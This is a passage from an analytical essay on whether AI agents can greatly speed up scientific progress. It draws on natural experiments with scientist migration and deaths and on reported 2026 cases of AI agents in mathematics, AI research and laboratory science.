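Here Δ (delta) is the drug's average benefit and σ (sigma) measures how much results vary between patients. The formula gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual level of certainty. If the benefit doubles, the trial needs only a quarter as many patients. A drug twice as good as Insilico hopes rentosertib will be could be tested on about 80 patients, and recruiting them would take six or seven months instead of 26. Approval would then come after about two years and four months.

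An even better drug would save little more time, because it would still need the year of treatment and the ten months of analysis and review. A large benefit also doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to find rare side effects. To be fairly sure that a side effect occurs in fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it. Regulators accept less certainty for a fatal disease than for a vaccine given to healthy people.

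Casgevy is the kind of treatment Amodei has in mind. The American approval for sickle cell disease relied on only 31 patients, 29 of whom went at least a year without a severe attack of pain. Yet nearly five years passed between the first patient and the first approval, because laboratories had to edit each patient's cells and doctors had to wait to see whether the attacks came back. Later therapies of the same type may go faster because regulators and manufacturers can learn from this one.

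Amodei thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. He considers that fast enough for his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, given a few attempts at each disease and many drugs in development at once. At rentosertib's pace, a single attempt would take slightly more than ten years. The forecast is therefore most plausible for infections and other diseases in which a good drug shows its effect within weeks. Amodei accepts that ageing plays out over decades, and he thinks the most important need for drugs against it may be a reliable way to measure how fast a person is ageing.

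## What happened when countries suddenly gained or lost top scientists

Natural experiments give better evidence than the schedule of a single drug or bomb project, which can't show how that project would have gone with different people. In a natural experiment, an outside event sharply changes one factor in some places but not in others. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists in 1933, Soviet mathematicians moved to the West when the Soviet Union collapsed, and some leading biologists have died in mid-career. In each case, the supply of top scientists changed for reasons unrelated to how well their field was doing.

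### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

On 7 April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. *Quality Matters* (Fabian Waldinger, 2010) counts 41 university mathematicians, 18% of the total, who lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. They included John von Neumann, the most cited mathematician in Waldinger's data. The dismissed mathematicians' articles from 1925 to 1932 received four times as many citations per person as the articles of those who stayed.

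The losses were uneven. Göttingen, one of the two leading departments, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the country's 33 departments lost nobody. When the education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics at Göttingen was doing without its Jewish influence, Hilbert replied, "There is really none any more." Most of the vacated posts stayed empty for years, partly because the German states refused to pay a new professor's salary on top of his predecessor's pension.

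Waldinger first studied students, following 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938. He compared how students' outcomes changed at departments that lost professors and at departments that did not. He measured the quality of professors by citations to their work. The table shows how much better students did if their professors were one standard deviation better (a measure of how much departments typically differed).

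| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Wrote something that others later cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at slightly more than half of the average. Some of the effect may reflect patronage rather than training, since a professor in exile could no longer help a student get a job in Germany. Patronage explains less of the difference in citations, because those came from mathematicians around the world over several decades.

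Professors who stayed in Germany fared much better after losing their colleagues. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger 2009), a draft covering all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, found that they published as much as before. The estimates for physics and chemistry are quite precise. With 95% confidence, they rule out that a one-point rise in colleagues' average quality, on a scale based on those colleagues' publications, added more than 0.03 articles a year to a physicist's average of 0.5, or more than 0.017 to a chemist's average of 1.7. The estimate for mathematicians is less precise and allows for a gain of about a tenth.

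Taking over a dismissed colleague's laboratory might have helped a professor publish more, which could have hidden the harm from losing that colleague. But Waldinger also found no effect on mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who didn't need laboratories. In the published version, Waldinger (2012) concluded that even very good scientists did not affect the output of the people around them.

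In the 2009 draft, losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce output, by about 13% for physicists and 16.5% for chemists. Output fell only for those who had written with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, and most of these pairs had worked at different universities. Mathematicians rarely wrote papers together at the time, so Waldinger could not calculate the effect for them.

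*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compared how the dismissals and the Allied bombing of university buildings affected whole departments. Losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output recovered.

This seems to conflict with the finding that professors published as much as ever after their colleagues left. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) explain in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* that the damaged departments later hired weaker people. Part of the decline was therefore a transfer of research to other places, because strong candidates who would once have gone to Göttingen, and many of the mathematicians it had dismissed, could work elsewhere.

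The comparison with bombing is good evidence that people were harder to replace than laboratories, which supports the argument about AI. But university laboratories of the 1930s were small by modern standards, and a country with money can rebuild one in a few years. If all of a field's experiments depend on one particle accelerator, losing it would probably do much more damage than losing a 1930s laboratory did.

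### German chemists and American patents

Moser and colleagues studied what the United States gained. Between 1933 and 1941, 93 of the 535 chemists teaching at German and Austrian universities lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in America. The American patent office sorts inventions into classes of technology. Sixty of these classes contained at least one patent by an émigré, and another 106 contained patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés. Patenting in those 106 classes shows what would probably have happened without the émigrés in the kinds of chemistry that Germans were good at.

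The study counted patents by American inventors from 1920 to 1970. After 1933, these rose by 31% in the émigrés' patent classes compared with the others. The émigrés' own 157 patents are far too few to explain the rise. It also can't be attributed to the 26 émigrés alone, because younger refugee chemists worked in the same fields.

The 31% estimate could be too high or too low, depending on who reached America and what they could work on there. Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent refugees, and prejudice kept others out of the most promising American work. DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2022) also found that dismissed academics were more likely to get out of Germany if they had ties to people who had left in the first two years.

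To get round this, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate from the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been choosing a field with America in mind, and found a rise of 71%. But the estimate shrinks when they allow for how fast each class was already growing before 1933, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is fairly secure.

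The gain came from people who were new to these fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented anything in any of the 166 classes. Americans who had invented something with an émigré became especially active after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s. The people who worked with those Americans also patented more, into the 1960s. A few experts had in effect trained new inventors, and the results took years to appear. AI copies would save the part of those years that people spent learning the field.

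### Soviet mathematicians in America

American mathematicians fared much worse when Soviet colleagues arrived. The Soviet government had kept its mathematicians largely isolated since the 1920s. In 1936 the newspaper Pravda attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin for saving his main results for foreign journals, and from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely at home and in Russian. They came to specialise in different subjects from the Americans. In the late 1980s they wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one.

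More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary (2012). Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared American mathematicians whose research overlapped heavily with Soviet specialities to those whose research did not. The comparison is fair because hardly anybody in the 1980s expected the Soviet Union to fall, so the Americans had not chosen their subjects to avoid the competition.

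American mathematicians in overlapping subjects published less after the Soviets arrived, and far less than Borjas and Doran expected from how American mathematicians' productivity had changed with age before 1992. They also became less likely to write a "home run" paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so the total hardly grew.

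Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to limited jobs and limited journal space. A department that hired a famous Soviet mathematician had one fewer job for an American, and journals did not expand to fit everything both groups could write. To separate these limits, they looked at other countries. Mathematicians in a country that received few émigrés kept their jobs but still had to compete with Soviet authors for pages in international journals. Losses varied with both the number of émigrés and how much a country's mathematicians relied on international journals, so both limits mattered.

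In the idea production equation, λ would be about zero if extra researchers added nothing to the total. That would seriously weaken the argument about AI, but the study can't establish it. If journals print a fixed number of papers, better mathematicians can't raise the count, even if they raise the quality. The Soviets also brought decades of theorems that few Americans had read, which a count of new papers leaves out.

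The new ideas were concentrated in the Soviet specialities, such as differential equations and probability. Some of these strengths came from Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow and his student Vladimir Arnold, who had no American equivalents. "It's been fantastic," the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told The New York Times in 1990 about the first visitors. Students whom the émigrés supervised accomplished more over their careers than other students at the same universities. But Americans faced the most competition in the same subjects where they had the most to learn from the Soviets. Students of American professors in those subjects did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains of the émigrés' students. Algebraic geometry was weak in the Soviet Union, so Americans in that field had little to learn from the émigrés and faced little competition from them.

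In a 2014 paper, Borjas and Doran studied the mathematicians who stayed behind when about a tenth of their colleagues left the Soviet Union. Jewish mathematicians were more likely to emigrate, so the share of a person's contacts with Jewish names predicted how many of them would go, whatever that person's own work was like. The effect depended on who those contacts were:

- Losing people at the same institution made no real difference.
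- When the share of competitors who emigrated was 10 percentage points higher, a mathematician published about 7% more papers a year.
- Mathematicians with outstanding coauthors published 8% less for every 10% of their collaborators who left.

The 7% gain is striking because the departing competitors were often very good. Mathematicians apparently gained more from the jobs, money and attention these competitors left behind than they lost from missing the competitors' ideas.

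### When a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) used the early, unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists to measure what a single leading scientist contributes. According to MIT News, the study followed 8,220 of the dead scientists' coauthors, counting their papers, citations and research grants. It compared them with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. After a star died, coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% on average and did not recover.

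Output fell most among coauthors who worked on the same questions as the star. Working nearby or being personally close to the star mattered less. This fits Waldinger's finding that German professors' output fell when they lost coauthors in other cities, but not when they lost colleagues in the same building. It also suggests that the star had been a source of ideas for coauthors, not just a friend or a well-connected ally.

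A later study found that such deaths could bring new people into a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the small research areas in which 452 star life scientists were active when they died early with similar areas whose stars survived. After a star's death, their collaborators published much less in these areas, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more (8.6% more on average, in an earlier draft of the paper). Many of these outsiders were new to the area. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

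The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. The draft describes intellectual, social and financial barriers to entry, and finds that outsiders came in only where the remaining scientists were less hostile to outside ideas. It concludes that stars tend to stay in charge of their fields "a bit too long". The increase means that a brilliant person can hold back work that others would have done, but it does not prove that a field is better off without its star, because the collaborators published fewer papers.

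### More talent or different talent

The results of these studies seem to vary widely, but they agree much better when sorted by each studied group's relationship to the scientists who came or left.

| Group | After top scientists left or died | After top scientists arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Worse careers in Germany | Better careers for the Soviet émigrés' own students |
| Colleagues in the same department | No clear change in Germany or the Soviet Union | Not measured |
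| Coauthors | Lower output in all three studies | More patents for Americans who had invented with German émigrés |
| Competitors | Higher output in the Soviet Union | Lower output in American mathematics |
| Newcomers to the field | More papers, and more highly cited ones, in the life sciences | More patents in American chemistry |

Exceptional scientists helped those who worked or studied with them. They did little for others already in the field, and often took jobs and attention from them. Even in American chemistry, the most favourable case, established inventors did not become more productive.

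Total output therefore depended on whether a field could grow. The patent office doesn't limit how many inventions it accepts, and a chemical company can hire another chemist if the work is profitable. Mathematics departments had a fixed number of posts and journals had a fixed number of pages, so newcomers mostly displaced existing mathematicians. AI copies wouldn't need posts and could read one another's results without waiting for a journal, so the Soviet case may be a poor guide to what they would do in mathematics. In laboratory science, they would compete for equipment and materials, whose supply can't grow as fast as the number of copies.

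The last row of the table shows that newcomers did well both when stars arrived and when stars died. These results are consistent because in both cases the field gained knowledge it had lacked. The German chemists taught Americans things that few Americans knew, much as Nikolaus Riehl's small group taught workers at a Soviet factory to make uranium. The outsiders who entered a field after a star's death knew a literature that the star's circle had not been using. The Soviet émigrés also brought new knowledge, but their profession had no room to grow, so they competed for jobs with the Americans who could best have used that knowledge.

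The difference matters for AI because copies of one model all know the same things. The first copies to enter a field could differ greatly from the people in it, because each would know the literature of every neighbouring subject, and hardly any human specialist does. They might have the effect the German chemists had, but in every field at once. The millionth copy would add labour but no new knowledge, which is Trammell's worry about a hundred Einsteins. If copies of one model also came to write most of a field's papers and judge most of its proposals, they could dominate it as a star scientist does, but without ever dying. Developers could reduce this risk by using several different models and leaving room for people who disagree with the models.

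### More output is not an earlier finish

All these studies measure how much a field or its scientists produce, in papers, citations, patents or successful students. None measures how long an industrial project took to finish, so they are evidence only about the rate of discovery. A field that produces 31% more patents a year gets through ten years' worth of invention in about seven years and eight months, but each invention may take as long as before.

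The changes were also tiny compared with the one that AI developers predict. Germany lost between 13% and 18% of its physicists, chemists and mathematicians, and the Soviet Union lost about a tenth of its mathematicians. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century of progress in a decade needs about 600 times as much research effort. The effects of losing about a tenth of a field's scientists are weak evidence for or against large gains from an increase of that size. Extra researchers might run out of useful things to do long before research effort had grown that much, or they might develop cheaper experiments that a slightly larger workforce would never have found.

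The scientists who fled Europe are best known for their work on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under a deadline. Moser and colleagues name Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and von Neumann as the core of the project, but they left physicists out of their study because much of that work was secret and little of it led to patents. The émigrés may well have brought the first bomb forward by months or years, but there is no similar project without them to compare against.

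## AI agents in research in 2026

No country has ever gained scientists on the scale that AI developers predict. In 2026 AI companies came closer than any country had, by running thousands of AI agents on a single problem. An agent is an AI model that uses a computer to work through a task on its own. That year, large amounts of expert thinking suddenly became cheap in some fields for the first time. It was not a full test of the "millions of von Neumanns" argument, because the agents did not match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. The gains were greatest in mathematics, which needs only computers. They were smaller in AI research, which also needs chips for experiments, and smallest in laboratory science.

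### Mathematics

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that the equations predict infinite speed after a finite time. The agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

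According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, after staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They split the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave the groups different problems, some of them easier. One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which ignore the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours.

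Because of that success, the staff decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler solution and switched them to a better version of the model when one became available. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

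Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do about 100 agent-years of continuous work. The true figure is probably lower, because many agents joined partway through. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, the agents who joined after its success worked for at most 38 hours, and the total could be as low as 43 agent-years.

An agent-year contains much more than a year of human thought. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, one person would need about 2,500 years of nonstop thinking to produce as many, and 10,000 mathematicians working 40-hour weeks would need about a year. The agents therefore thought roughly 25 to 60 times as fast as people, which is within the range Amodei gave for powerful AI. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's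 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The number of agents doesn't fully explain the result, because people had already found a promising approach. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed forcing, the method the agents used. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had meanwhile used AI models to prove that the Euler equations can blow up under an outside force.

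Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing only after hearing about this work. OpenAI denies seeing any of the work before its release, and says it had given separate groups of agents every version of the problem, including those with a force. It accepts that its effort began with a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Even a rumour can help, because a company will spend more on a problem if it thinks somebody has just solved a similar one.

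The need for human work had also slowed Buckmaster and Alpöge. A computer had confirmed their proof, but the explanation their AI models wrote was barely readable, Scientific American reports. When OpenAI finished, the two were still working through it step by step to write a version other mathematicians could follow.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed on his blog. OpenAI's 10,000 agents had tried every version of the problem in September, but their proof needed a force. The comparison is uneven, because Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI and had ten more weeks, during which they could study OpenAI's proof. Still, the result suggests that a good choice of approach can matter more than a large number of agents.

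Agents have also checked old proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 significant discrepancies with the published proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a problem found in one published argument and the different route used to prove the result.

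In 2012 a team led by the mathematician Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, after six years of work. Axiom's project covered far more material in about a ninetieth of the time, though Gonthier's team had to build many of its basic tools first. Nine days after announcing the classification, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines of Lean.

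| Project | Agents | Time | Continuous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | about 7 agent-months |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 43 to 100 agent-years |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | perhaps 2 to 6 agent-years |

Formalizing the longest proof in mathematics took far fewer agents than Navier–Stokes because people had already found the proof. Axiom could give its agents a plan listing the statements to prove. In Lean, one agent can assume a statement that another is still proving, so the agents could work on many parts at once. The Navier–Stokes agents had no such plan, and most of their work probably went into attempts that failed.

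Both projects were also quick because a mathematician can check a proof by thinking, and a computer can check a Lean proof, without waiting for anything to grow, arrive or heal. In terms of Amdahl's law, thinking makes up almost the whole project, which is true in few other fields.

### AI research

AI researchers also work entirely on computers, but they have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Training takes time and chips, however good the idea is.

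*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on how much agents help. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

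METR, the evaluation organisation where Cotra works, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, in a little under two years models would succeed half the time at such tasks that take a person a full working year.

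A computer can check the answers to these tasks. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, two of which are described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is hard to do for problems like choosing a new research direction, where nobody can say quickly whether an answer is good.

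### Why faster tasks may not mean faster progress

Improving an AI model takes many steps. Somebody has to think of an improvement, write the code to test it, run the test, find the bugs and add the improvement to a large training run. If one step fails, the rest are wasted. If an improvement took five tasks in a row and agents had a 46% chance of finishing each one without help, they would finish all five only about 2% of the time.

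AI agents still need people to step in during research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that agents did very little high-level planning. As agents take over the easy tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit how fast research moves.

Duplicated work may reduce the gain further. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its researchers did. If an agent's day of work were worth as much as a person's, the company would have had 4.1 times as much research effort as without agents. In the idea production function, that makes progress 4.1 times as fast if λ is 1, twice as fast if λ is 0.5, and less than 1.3 times as fast if λ is 1/6, the value that fits Aschenbrenner's assumption. The real gain was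 probably lower in each case because the agents needed so much steering.

The supply of chips also limits research. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure computers because early tests suggested they might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, researchers used 59% fewer chips for training experiments on those models, but greater use on other models offset about 85% of the drop. The researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

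Agents have also removed some waits. OpenAI's teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding office hours, because agents now solve most of these problems. A researcher might now wait a few minutes for help that once took a day. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to shorten waits as well as the time spent thinking.

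### How much faster AI research has become

The best evidence on overall progress comes from Google and Anthropic, and it points in different directions.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had taken over some parts of the work, but people remained involved, and a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's own index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate. Its newest model was better than the trend predicted, but Google attributed this to more computing power and a bigger investment in the project.

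By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic. In an interview he named recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as a major reason for Gemini's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents already control some of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. The October finding probably deserves more weight, because a company has reason to be careful about what it claims in a safety report, while an executive talking about a product has the opposite incentive. However, the company may have changed a lot in a month.

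*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, which would mean that AI alone made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

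METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude there had been one sudden jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. But outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

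A doubling is far less than the tenfold increase Aschenbrenner predicts, but he expects that increase only after AI has taken over all the research. A doubling is still more than some well-informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### An intelligence explosion in a data centre

If AI research keeps accelerating, it could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly make themselves smarter by improving their own algorithms, without new chips. This would avoid most of the physical delays of earlier projects, since nobody would have to build a factory. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson of Forethought discussed what might prevent such an explosion.

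Some of the best ideas work only at large scale, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of extrapolating from many small experiments. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is beneficial only in large models. The same is true of mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each token. An automated researcher that tested such an idea on a small model might see no benefit and drop it. To avoid that mistake, it would have to run large experiments, and a company with a fixed number of chips can run only a few of those at a time.

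Tillman and Davidson also discussed whether AI might run out of useful data, or excel at laboratory tests without being much use in the real world. Davidson thinks neither would stop an explosion. METR's results give some reason to worry about the second, because models have improved fastest on tasks that a computer can check. A company that measured its progress by those tasks could mistake better scores for better research. It might still get an explosion in coding and mathematics, followed by much slower progress elsewhere.

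How far the explosion could go is even less certain. One estimate comes from extrapolating the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula relating a model's performance to its size and the amount of data it learns from. It implies that an ideal brain could be the size of a honeybee's if it learned for a million years. Tillman doubts that estimate, with good reason, since researchers fitted the formula to models nothing like a honeybee's brain. He and Davidson point out that AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions, and they discuss the case for publishing it.

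### Laboratory science

Outside computing, agents have so far produced ideas faster than laboratories can test them. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech released a study of this, *AI in Science: Early Insights*. They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and listed 2,690 specialised AI models for science.

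In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), researchers reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI. In a 40-hour week, this would let someone get about 1.2 times as much done. But 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking what the AI produced. Someone who spent exactly a quarter would get 1.15 times as much done.

These savings have moved the delays to other parts of the work. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Some 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Amdahl's law predicts this shift when only the thinking gets faster.

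The scientists in the survey estimated their own savings, and they were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI more than most. The survey also didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led it, suspects that many are worth testing. If so, a longer list could still help, because a laboratory that can run only ten experiments will learn more from the best ten ideas out of 1,000 than from the best ten out of 20. But picking the best ten requires the kind of judgement that models lack.

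The work needed to check an AI's output also depends on the field. To check an AI's prediction of what a protein does, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. As Gamble puts it, checking the output in such fields "is the experiment". Better models would make fewer mistakes, but scientists would still need to run the experiment to find out which predictions were right. For a drug, they would then need years of tests in patients, as the rentosertib trials show.

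### Laboratories run by robots

Robots could help with the backlog. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials day and night. Robots mix powders, bake them and measure the results, and an AI agent uses each result to choose the next experiment. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

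Working 168 hours a week instead of 40 accounts for a factor of about four. The rest of the speedup presumably comes from handling many samples at once and leaving shorter gaps between steps, since powder takes just as long to bake in a robotic lab. So the A-Lab probably raises the rate of discovery by much more than it shortens any single experiment. This is still a big advantage in a field where researchers have to try thousands of recipes.

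The laboratory still needs people. If a rack jams or a sample spills, work stops until someone fixes the problem, often a graduate student who gets a message and tries to do it remotely. People also have to check the results, because a laboratory that works 100 times as fast can make mistakes that much faster too. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the A-Lab's scientists later had to correct the paper.

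Most experiments are harder to automate than experiments with baking powder. James Zou, who builds AI systems for biomedical research at Stanford, told Hall that robots can mainly do some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

General-purpose AI models are not yet good at controlling robots. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test called WorldLeague in *Import AI 483* (Clark, 2026). It has 60 simulated tasks, such as finding an object, arranging several objects or putting a room back as it was. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13 tasks (21.67%), and GPT-6 Astra completed eight. Models would probably do worse with real robots, which also have to cope with worn parts and slippery surfaces. Models with these scores would still need people for most laboratory work.

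An AI that could predict the results of experiments would need fewer robots. Clark also describes MatScope, a set of tests that researchers in China and Singapore built to measure this ability in materials science. They gave models 200 tasks about aluminium and other alloys, and the success rates ranged from 13.5% to 19%. When the researchers then let the models search the relevant papers for some of the tasks they had failed, Astra's score rose only from 17.8% to 19.4% and Fable's from 15.2% to 19.4%.

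In the last test, the models forecast the results of 20 investigations and revised their forecasts as some of the results came in. Fable improved from 21% to 38%, and Astra from 32% to 37.5%. New data helped Fable far more than reading did. This is evidence, at least for today's models, against the idea that a clever enough mind could skip most experiments by studying old results. AI weather models could learn from decades of global records, but no similar records exist for alloys.

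### Many geniuses or one mind repeated

Trammell worries that identical copies will share the same blind spots. To avoid this in their work on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and told them to try a variety of approaches. The staff later used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's best insights and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this help. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a group left to itself, so how much the variety helped is unknown. But copies of one model can evidently explore different ideas if somebody directs them to.

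Giving the copies different blind spots is harder. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Copies of a single model would presumably make even more similar mistakes.

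Shared errors sharply reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose n copies each estimate how well an experiment will work, and r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this number of independent ones:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is zero, a million copies are worth a million independent opinions. If r is 0.1, they are worth only ten, and if it is 0.5, only two. The formula applies to copies judging the same question. A million copies each working on a different question would still do a million times as much work as one copy, though they might all make the same kind of mistake.

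Whether a team does better than a single agent also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. On a financial analysis task that agents could split into separate parts, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The models were weaker than today's, and better ones may lose less time to coordination.

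About half of the scientists in the Google survey said that AI had encouraged them to choose safer projects. If thousands of laboratories ask copies of the same few models what to study next, many may get similar answers. In mathematics, Lean will reject a faulty step even if 10,000 agents agree with it. Biologists have no equivalent check for a list of promising experiments, and a thousand recommendations of the same experiment from one model provide little more evidence than a single recommendation.
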